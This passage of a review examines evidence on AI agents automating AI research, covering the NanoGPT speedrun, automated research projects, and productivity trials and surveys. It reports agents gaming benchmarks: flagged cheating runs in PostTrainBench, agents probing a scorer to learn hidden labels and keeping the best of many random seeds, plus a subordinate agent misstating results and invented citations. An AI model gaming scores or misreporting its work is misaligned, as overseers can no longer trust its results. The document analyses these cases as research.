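General know-how can therefore produce large gains without any leaked answers. It is unknown how much of the rise from 17% to 70% came from know-how, better models or leaks, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Kaggle work is also quite different from building a leading language model, because someone has already chosen the question and collected the data.

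### The price of one per cent

The NanoGPT speedrun tests agents on code that people have already worked hard to speed up, unlike the training-code task, which starts with slow code. In this public contest, volunteers train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two, a 33-fold speedup. Muon, the optimiser that outperformed AdamW, came out of this contest, so improvements found at a small scale can be useful in much larger models.

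METR used the speedrun to introduce the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent is more cost-effective than the researchers below that budget and less cost-effective above it.

METR first estimated what an improvement costs when people make it. Two leading contributors estimated that they had spent about 142 hours on six records, which together made training 9.8% faster, or roughly 14 hours for each per cent. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the code, and multiplied those estimates by 1.58 because they were lower than the contributors' own. This gave about 16 hours for each further per cent, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

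The totals are consistent with this price. From the nineteenth record onwards, contributors did work worth about $200,000 and cut training time by 57%. That is equivalent to 84 successive cuts of 1% (0.99^84 ≈ 0.43), at about $2,400 each.

The estimate is still rough because it leaves out the published research that contributors drew on and the roughly 500 hours that one of them spent over a year thinking and talking about ideas. Contributors needed little computing power, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Most of the time they counted went into ideas that failed.

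METR then had six models work on the 78th record, a program that trained the model in 85.56 seconds. Each had access to 32 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model fees and experiments combined. Training times vary from run to run, so METR reran the promising versions more than 40 times to check which gains were real.

The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The other four models, which included GPT-5.2, made real improvements and had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two best were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5:

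| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed speedup | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Share of that speedup the contest's maintainer would accept | about 60% | about 50% |
| Expenditure horizon if people need $2,500 for each 1% | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Expenditure horizon if people need $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| Expenditure horizon if people need $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's central estimate is that $10,000 worth of human work would have made training about 4% faster, or about $2,500 for each 1% speedup. If Opus 4.8 used its whole budget, each 1% cost about $6,700 with Opus 4.8 and about $10,000 with GPT-5.5. These costs rise to about $11,000 and $20,000 when counting only the changes that the maintainer would accept.

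Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its set-up used chips wastefully. A better set-up would have made the same gains cheaper, but METR does not expect it would have made them larger. Progress was quick at the start of a run and then flattened out.

This flattening explains why a company gains little by rerunning a cheap agent. METR compares agents to apple pickers who can reach only some of the apples. The first picker collects those apples for less than a taller picker would charge, but a second picker of the same height finds few left.

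The maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas acceptable but described most of them as "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, largely by varying a few settings. Human contributors more often change the architecture or the way the program uses the hardware, and such changes are more likely to help other models. In one clear exception, GPT-5.5 measured where the program was losing time and rewrote the code that feeds it data. This made training 0.4% faster, and the maintainer called it the "coolest one" of the batch.

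METR concludes that agents working alone have so far had minimal effect on the speedrun, on which people have done about $250,000 worth of work. That is fair for the models METR tested, but The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the newest ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, are missing. The horizons also depend heavily on what people's work costs. If each per cent really cost people $10,000, both agents would have been better value than people for almost the whole run.

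The speedrun also provides some evidence about how quickly ideas get harder to find. As training time fell from three minutes to 1.5 minutes, the cost of each further per cent of improvement stayed about the same. In the Jones equation that would put β close to 0, which favours acceleration. But one doubling of speed is very little evidence, and METR doubts that the pattern holds over a wider range. Over the whole contest, the cost of each per cent rose from about $200 in the early records, when contributors could borrow known techniques, to $2,500 later.

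Agents look much cheaper on other tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, calculates that a model costs about 3% as much as a person on tasks as long as the model's time horizon. Many of those tasks have a defined goal that a competent engineer can reach. In the speedrun, dozens of people had already made the improvements they could find, so an agent had to find something they had missed. Agents will save companies far more money on routine tasks than on code that experts have already optimised.

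### Choosing the next step

All these tests give the agent its goal. Researchers also have to decide what to try next, and Anthropic has tested this with records of its own staff's work. The records were of sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 sessions, Anthropic found a point where the researcher made an unhelpful choice about what to do next. Various Claude models read the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done.

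Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 cases, chance could move either figure by about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so neither figure means that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won about 20% of those comparisons. At win rates of 64% against weak decisions and 20% against strong ones, Claude would win more than half of all comparisons only if over two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were weak.

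The 20% result makes the main one more believable in one respect, because a judge biased toward Claude's suggestions would have favored them in both sets. But the judge assessed proposals rather than results, and a sensible proposal may still fail when tried. Anthropic calls the 64% an early signal and says that large gaps remain in how well Claude chooses goals.

A model that is better than its user at noticing bad decisions could still be very useful. A researcher could ask it for a second opinion whenever an investigation stalled, and ignore it when the work was going well. But people often don't know at the time which of their decisions are weak.

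### Why scores overstate usefulness

A good test needs a clear goal and a score that a computer can calculate quickly, but much of AI research has neither. METR points out that the value of a new pretraining method may become clear only after a company has spent millions of dollars on computing power. Tests that researchers can afford to run hundreds of times leave out this kind of work, where agents get the least feedback.

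Developers can also train models on tasks like those in the tests. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate many post-training tasks for agents to learn from. Training on these tasks could make agents better at real post-training, as intended. It could also raise their PostTrainBench scores much more than their usefulness, which would be an example of the narrow progress that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

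Some models have already learned the answers to the tasks they are tested on. When METR started its agents from an older version of the NanoGPT program, the agents reproduced improvements that people had made after that version. METR discarded those runs and started again from a more recent record, where it found no sign that the models had learned the improvements that followed.

Agents sometimes raise their scores by breaking the rules. In PostTrainBench, checks for cheating flagged 12 of Claude Opus 4.6's 84 runs (14%), more than any other agent's in that round. Opus 4.6 also had the highest overall score, and Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flagged runs.

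The published averages already include penalties for the runs that the checks caught. A company using these agents would have to do the same checking itself, which would use up some of the time the agents saved. It could not safely skip checking the best results, because an unusually high score may be a sign of cheating.

Even honest work that passes every automatic test may not be good enough to use. Parker Whitfill and colleagues at METR reported in March 2026 that maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not revise their work after a review. Maintainers have to work with the code for years, so they care whether it is readable and fits the rest of the project, which the tests do not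 measure.

The NanoGPT maintainer had similar objections. Some of the changes he rejected did make training faster, but only because the agent had tailored them to the contest's exact target. A company that copied them into another training program would probably gain nothing.

Tests can also make agents look less useful than they are, because the agents work alone. A researcher who noticed that an agent had spent a day adjusting settings could stop it and suggest a better idea, which the agent could then test faster than the researcher could. METR expects a researcher and an agent together to do better than either alone, if people use agents sensibly. Checking this would require an experiment that compares similar researchers working with and without AI.

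## Attempts at whole research projects

In benchmarks, people still do much of the work of a research project, including choosing the question, deciding what evidence would answer it and explaining the results. Several teams have given AI systems most or all of this work and published accounts of how it went.

### The AI Scientist

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, an article in *Nature*, describe the AI Scientist, a system that starts from a broad topic and produces a finished machine learning paper. It works in four steps:

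1. A language model proposes ideas, each with a plan of experiments, and searches the literature to discard those that resemble existing work.
2. The system writes code and runs the experiments. It tries many variations of a program, repairs those that crash and builds on the most promising.
3. It writes the paper from its notes and charts, and looks up earlier work to cite.
4. An automated reviewer combines five AI-written reviews into a decision to accept or reject the paper.

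The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop on methods that had not worked as hoped, held at the 2025 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. People gave the system this theme and picked the most promising outputs at each stage, but did not edit the papers. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One of the three papers got scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the highest-scoring paper if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned from the start.

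The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three typical submissions each have a 70% chance, at least one gets in 97% of the time. One success in three attempts therefore shows that the system can write an acceptable workshop paper, but not that it does so as reliably as the people who usually submit there. Lu and colleagues also reviewed the papers themselves and concluded that one met the workshop's standard and none met the conference's. They point out that the system would have produced the same papers without any selection by people, only at a greater total cost, but someone would still have had to find the good ones.

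The automated reviewer could not safely do that job. It predicts conference decisions with 66% accuracy when accepted and rejected papers count equally, which is about as well as one human committee predicts another's decisions. But it accepted 52% of the papers from 2025 that the conference had rejected, while the human committee accepted only 17% of the papers that the other had rejected. The team relied on this lenient reviewer for its finding that newer models write better papers.

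Scores in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) are also hard to interpret. An AI reviewer gave 39 papers by Anthropic's agent Claude Code an average score of 5.45, between the averages for rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59) human papers at ICLR. But the two human averages are only 0.25 points apart, and the scores of the agent's papers had a standard deviation of 0.70.

### Safety projects with a score

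Two projects published through Anthropic gave teams of agents a problem in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong model when its only supervisor is a weaker one, since people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A small model judged which of two chatbot replies was better, often wrongly. The agents looked for ways to train a larger model on these judgements without passing on the mistakes. Their score was the "performance gap recovered":

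score = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The teacher's value is the small model's accuracy, the student's value is the larger model's accuracy after training, and the ceiling is the larger model's accuracy when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. People supplied the problem, the data, the scoring, the code for existing methods and a different broad direction for each agent. Agents given no direction concentrated on a few approaches and improved more slowly. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called proposing directions "the only meaningful role a human played in this research".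 That leaves out the substantial effort Wen and colleagues put into making the scoring and the data hard to cheat.

The agents found ways to cheat anyway. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn the correct labels. Others trained the same model many times with different random starting points and kept the best result. Results on other data are therefore more informative than the 0.97. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

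*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) had a broader scope, covering ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and unsupported claims, with three to five benchmarks for each. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods for small open models, and tested each method with about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on the benchmarks, so a method that helped on two benchmarks and did nothing on a third scored zero. Methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities were also rejected.

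For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untreated model on a further benchmark that the agents knew nothing about. This is stronger evidence than a high score on the original benchmarks, because the agents could not have tailored their methods to the new one. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For seven of the behaviours, the team also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The team carried out each idea as written. In all seven cases, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average.

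Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not see how their ideas performed and then improve them. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. In three of the seven cases, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, so there was hardly any human result to beat. A researcher with 150 attempts might have done much better but would have cost far more, since the team paid its researchers $150 an hour and an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees.

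Starting from a human idea did not help either. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that began from one as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. In the weak-to-strong project, by contrast, directions from people helped. One possible reason is that the later agents began with a survey of published methods, which may have given them enough variety.

In the experiment closest to a feedback loop, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was trying to get a high score on that same audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

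### Questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions that no program could mark. The team took a central question from each of two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, another leading conference, had an agent write its own paper on it, and asked researchers who had written the original to grade the result. One question was about controlling the personality traits of language models, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resembles the data it was built for. The team avoided blind peer review because it is unreliable. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the results implied that a second round of reviewing would reject about half of the accepted papers.

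The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model fees, and access to chips. People stepped in three times: to fix a software bug, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable draft. The agents did all the research engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines, although most of the colleagues the team surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. But the people who wrote the original papers gave the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. When the team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, it saw nearly all the same weaknesses.

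The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core team are also known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is close, and they disclose this. Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed, since an agent that succeeded on 30% of such questions would still fail twice in a row about half the time. The written reviews are more informative. The graders found similar faults in both papers, many of which the agents' own AI reviewers had noticed.

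*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four earlier attempts with weaker models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and Claude for coding. The system generated ideas by combining published papers, and people chose four after consulting those papers' authors. Three attempts failed. The fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. Three AI reviewers and one human expert reviewed the paper, and the human rated it a borderline accept.

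Trehan and Chopra put AI's share of the writing at 95% or more on the conference's form. They also describe two rounds of editing by people and Claude together. The second round may have changed few words, but it toned down overly optimistic claims, which are among the faults most likely to mislead a reader.

The accepted papers and the two rejected ones reported mainly negative results, meaning that a method did not work. Negative results are useful if the method was tested fairly, and the ICLR workshop was looking for them. But agents can also produce them by giving up on an idea too early.

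### Where the projects went wrong

The NeurIPS authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. As those hypotheses failed, the agents moved to narrower and less interesting ones. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent failed to build a detector, so it decided to argue that no detector of the kind it had tried could work. Some of the AI Scientist's ideas were naive from the start.

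Execution was the main problem in the older projects. In one of Trehan and Chopra's attempts, training for a new planning method ran into computing limits after only 1% of its steps. The agent switched to a simpler standard method, dropping the idea it was supposed to test. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study handled technical obstacles much better, but their experiments were too small. Both Opus 4.8 runs ended with more than half of the money for model fees unspent, even though the agents could check their budgets at any time.

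The agents also drew conclusions that the evidence did not support. After testing a handful of signals inside a model, one agent concluded that no such signal could help, which the grader Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". AI reviewers had raised the same objection. The agents responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats and weakening their claims, when they needed to run a better experiment or start again. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when research is hard to check, agents and people could both miss the same systematic mistakes and become confident that an unsafe system is safe.

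The reports were poor. Both rejected papers were over the page limit, and the graders found them dense and hard to follow. Trehan and Chopra's agent forgot its early notes and wrote a draft that read like a list of experiments, with no explanation of why they were run. The AI Scientist sometimes invented or garbled citations. But Kirgis and colleagues found no deliberate misreporting in the final papers. In five cases a subordinate agent misstated a result, and the main agent caught the error each time.

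Older models struggled to make the code work, while newer ones had more trouble deciding what to do after disappointing results, though the projects are too different for a precise comparison. Kirgis and colleagues cite two other tests where similar faults appeared. In a post-training experiment by the AI Village project, poor choice of data was a main cause of failure. On PostTrainBench, people had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up.

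### How good the ideas are

AI can produce research ideas that experts rate highly before anyone tests them. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a study with more than 100 researchers in language processing, experts judged ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas, and on average as more exciting and more likely to work.

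Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested whether these ideas led to better research. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas. The researchers spent about 100 hours each, could change experimental details but not the central method, and wrote a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers blind. The table gives the average scores out of 10:

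| | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether a method will work, while reviewers of a finished project can look at the results and notice missing comparisons. The human ideas scored higher after execution, but with only 43 projects the difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas looked better as proposals than they turned out to be, but it does not show that the human ideas were better.

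People spent less time on the AI ideas, 94 hours on average against 113, which could explain part of the drop. But reviewers found the code equally good in both sets of projects, and the projects equally faithful to the original ideas. A more important limitation is that the AI ideas came from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024.

Work with newer models also suggests that novelty is a poor predictor of quality. Chen and colleagues ran two extra agents that could use only methods a language model rated as sufficiently novel. The winning methods got much higher novelty ratings than the human ideas and did at least as well on the benchmarks as methods from ordinary runs. In the separate behavioural audit, the novel method was much better at reducing power-seeking but worse at reducing flattery.

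### Predicting which ideas will work

Better foresight would let researchers drop bad ideas without testing them. If one idea in 20 works and each test takes two weeks, finding a good idea takes about 40 weeks on average. A forecaster that could pick out ideas with a one-in-five chance of success would cut that to ten weeks.

Experts are not very good at such forecasts. In the study by Si and colleagues, the scores ideas received beforehand were mostly only weakly related to those of the finished projects. Wen and colleagues say their agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that AI systems can, in some situations, predict which ideas will work more accurately than human experts. Such predictions could save a lot of computing power, but outperforming experts, who forecast poorly, doesn't mean the predictions are accurate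 enough to replace experiments.

Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict the results of experiments, so that researchers can run expensive experiments only on the most promising ideas. Automated research could provide the training data, because agents record every failed attempt, while people usually publish only what worked. A model trained on these records would probably be least reliable on ideas unlike any that agents had tried.

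### Why a score makes such a difference

Claude Opus 4.8 beat the researchers' ideas in one project and produced two rejected papers in another, so the choice of model cannot explain the different outcomes. The most likely explanation is that only one project had an automatic score. An agent with a score and a half-hour test can try 150 methods and keep the best, so it can succeed even if most of its ideas are bad. Without a score, it has to work out whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong or the experiment was too weak.

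AI reviews did not fill this gap. The agents' own reviewer correctly never recommended acceptance, but its verdicts did not show the agents whether a particular change had helped. The reviewer might have rejected good papers too, but Kirgis and colleagues had none to test it on.

The two projects differ in other ways too. Improving a small model's behaviour is less demanding than satisfying experts at a leading conference, and the agents used different software. A cleaner experiment would give the same agents two similar problems, only one of which has a score.

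The published cases also cannot establish a general success rate, because teams choose which problems to attempt and which results to publish. A success shows that a system can do something at least once. Chen and colleagues have the broadest evidence, with ten behaviours and 1,601 methods, but they chose behaviours that already had benchmarks.

The practical question for AI companies is how much of their research they can turn into problems with a trustworthy score. Wen and colleagues expect the main human task in alignment research to shift from proposing and testing ideas to designing such scores. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the development of leading models depends on open-ended research. If most of that development consists of improving results on measures that engineers already trust, agents could speed it up considerably before they can write a good research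 paper.

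## Trials and surveys of people who work with AI

In most of the tests and projects so far, agents worked with little or no help. Inside AI companies, people mostly use agents as assistants, so the effect of AI on the pace of research depends largely on how much faster those people work. The easiest way to find out is to ask them, and the gains they report have climbed from modest in early 2025 to about twelvefold at one company in October 2026. Researchers who time people's work or count what they produce have found much smaller gains. Nearly all of these measurements cover software developers in general, so they apply mainly to the coding part of AI research.

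### A trial decided by coin flips

Comparing tasks that people did with AI to tasks they did without it can mislead. If a developer uses AI for easy tasks and does the hard ones by hand, the AI tasks will take less time even if AI doesn't help. A randomised trial avoids this by having the developer list the tasks first, then flipping a coin for each one to decide whether AI is allowed. Over many tasks the two groups should be about equally hard, so a difference in average time comes from AI.

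*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run at METR between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The average task took two hours. When the coin flip allowed AI, the developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

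Before the coin flips, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting a cut of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists a cut of 38%.

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was about the effect of AI. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. Writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them took more time than this freed. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

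Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing the slowdown to other settings. These developers knew their projects extremely well, including much that nobody had written down, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. In two earlier trials, developers were 21% and 56% faster with AI, but they worked on invented tasks, such as writing a very basic web server. The tools have also changed so much since early 2025 that the 19% figure is now mainly of historical interest. The gap of about 40 percentage points between perceived and measured speed is still relevant, because many later estimates rely on people's own sense of how fast they work.

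### Developers who will not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February, in an update that also explains why it does not trust them:

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
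|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so we cannot conclude from these numbers alone that AI made anyone faster. METR still thinks it probably did, and by more than the table suggests, because the people and tasks that AI would help most were missing. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

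Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't speed up the rest. With AI, all ten take 15 hours instead of 20, a saving of 25%. If the developer holds back four of the five tasks where AI helps, the remaining six take 11 hours instead of 12, and the trial would show a saving of only 8%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It believes the refusals were mainly due to developers' higher expectations of AI, but that the lower rate probably contributed. Some of these developers might have agreed to work without AI at the old rate, so the refusals are an unreliable guide to how much AI helps.

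Some participants were less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others struggled to report their hours because they would start an agent on one task and work on something else while it ran. If an agent runs for two hours and its user spends ten minutes of that time on the task, it is unclear whether the task took ten minutes or two hours.

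METR concludes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The trial's design will keep getting less reliable as AI improves, because developers will be less willing to work without it and the trial will miss more of the work where AI helps most.

The alternatives also have problems. METR could run shorter trials at higher pay, but each hour of work would cost more. It could set the tasks itself so that developers couldn't hold any back, but the work would be less like their own. It could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole trial. That would stop developers from picking tasks, but even more of them would probably refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

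### What technical workers report

Surveys avoid these problems because nobody has to give up AI. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value they produced, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much with AI, depending on the wording of the question.

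Increases in speed and in value can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. Imagine a researcher who spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on analysis without AI. In the other ten hours, she uses AI to build charts and dashboards that would have taken 90 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 120 hours, so she is three times as fast. But she would never have spent 90 hours on charts and dashboards. If an hour of building them by hand is worth a fifth as much as an hour of analysis, her week is worth 30 + 90/5 = 48 hours of analysis, or 1.2 times the value of a 40-hour week spent on analysis alone.

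Even the value figures may be too high. Looking back, respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, but that month was in the middle of the period when METR's trial found a slowdown. Both results could be correct because the two groups did different work, but the trial's participants had also believed that AI was helping them. METR examined seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

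METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group. METR suspects this is because they know about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed and adjust for it, though they may also adjust too much or do work that AI helps less. The sample is another weakness, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and people who are enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to reply.

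Respondents' behaviour might be more informative than their estimates. The median participant said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because a language model estimated the salaries. An employee's willingness to pay also differs from the value of the work, most of which goes to the employer. METR suggests a stricter version in which some participants would actually lose their AI tools for a month.

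### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Survey answers matter most for the feedback loop when they come from inside a leading AI company, and Anthropic has published results from surveys of its own staff. Its surveys about Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. When METR reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report, it found that the staff survey cited there provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the survey. With such coarse options, a model that made people 1.5 times as productive could end up in the same category as one that made them three times as productive.

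Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which matters more in a small survey. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which takes account of the corrections it expected, METR had no remaining objection to how Anthropic presented the evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but based this conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

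The fourfold figure that Cunningham and colleagues used in their model comes from Anthropic's next survey, a poll of 130 employees on the workplace chat service Slack. Anthropic reported it in the system card (the document that describes a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The sample was much better, but Anthropic published hardly any details of the poll. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that "four times" could mean at least three things:

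- AI helps as much as if every employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.
- AI helps as much as having four times as many employees.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

The first would be an enormous change. The second is worth less because extra people duplicate some of each other's work. The third is the easiest to achieve, as the researcher with the dashboards shows. Redwood guesses, with low confidence, that the figure for the first is about 1.55 times, and it believes that well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

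By October 2026 the reported gains were much larger. The Indian Express reported that, in METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research, employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that with Claude Mythos 5. These averages come from informal Slack polls and interviews with people who had chosen to use the newest model, so they are very weak evidence of a twelvefold gain. The increase is more informative than the level, because if people exaggerate by about the same factor each time, a doubling in their answers still reflects a real improvement. However, some of the increase could also come from growing enthusiasm or from people using AI for more low-value tasks.

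Both METR and Redwood want AI companies to run better surveys. METR recommends defining the question in terms of value. It also recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the whole team's output more accurately than engineers judge their own gains. Redwood would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about the different meanings of uplift than from a representative sample.

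### Counting finished work

Companies also have records of what their engineers produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds it to the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

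The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers proposed an average of 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. The official measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose by a factor of 2.31.

Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so he and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their preferred estimate is that by April 2026 AI had multiplied output per developer by 1.46. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up over months of use. The effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Estimates of the average effect over the whole period after adoption range from 14% to 42%, depending on the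 method.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that people were not splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the latter change is too small to distinguish from chance. This difference fits the slowdown in METR's first trial, where the projects were about ten years old on average. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry because this company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

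Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because by then many apparent non-users were using AI privately. Commits, the small batches in which developers save their changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code. The increase reached 140% with agents that work alongside the developer, and 180% with agents that also work unattended. Measured at other stages of software development, the combined effect of all these tools looks very different:

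| What developers produce | Output as a multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by people's remaining part in each stage. Someone has to combine the code into a working product, check it and decide that it is ready for users. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For illustration, take a single stage in which the two count equally. If AI multiplies its part by *x* and human effort stays the same, the standard formula gives:

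output = (½ × *x*^(−3) + ½)^(−1/3)

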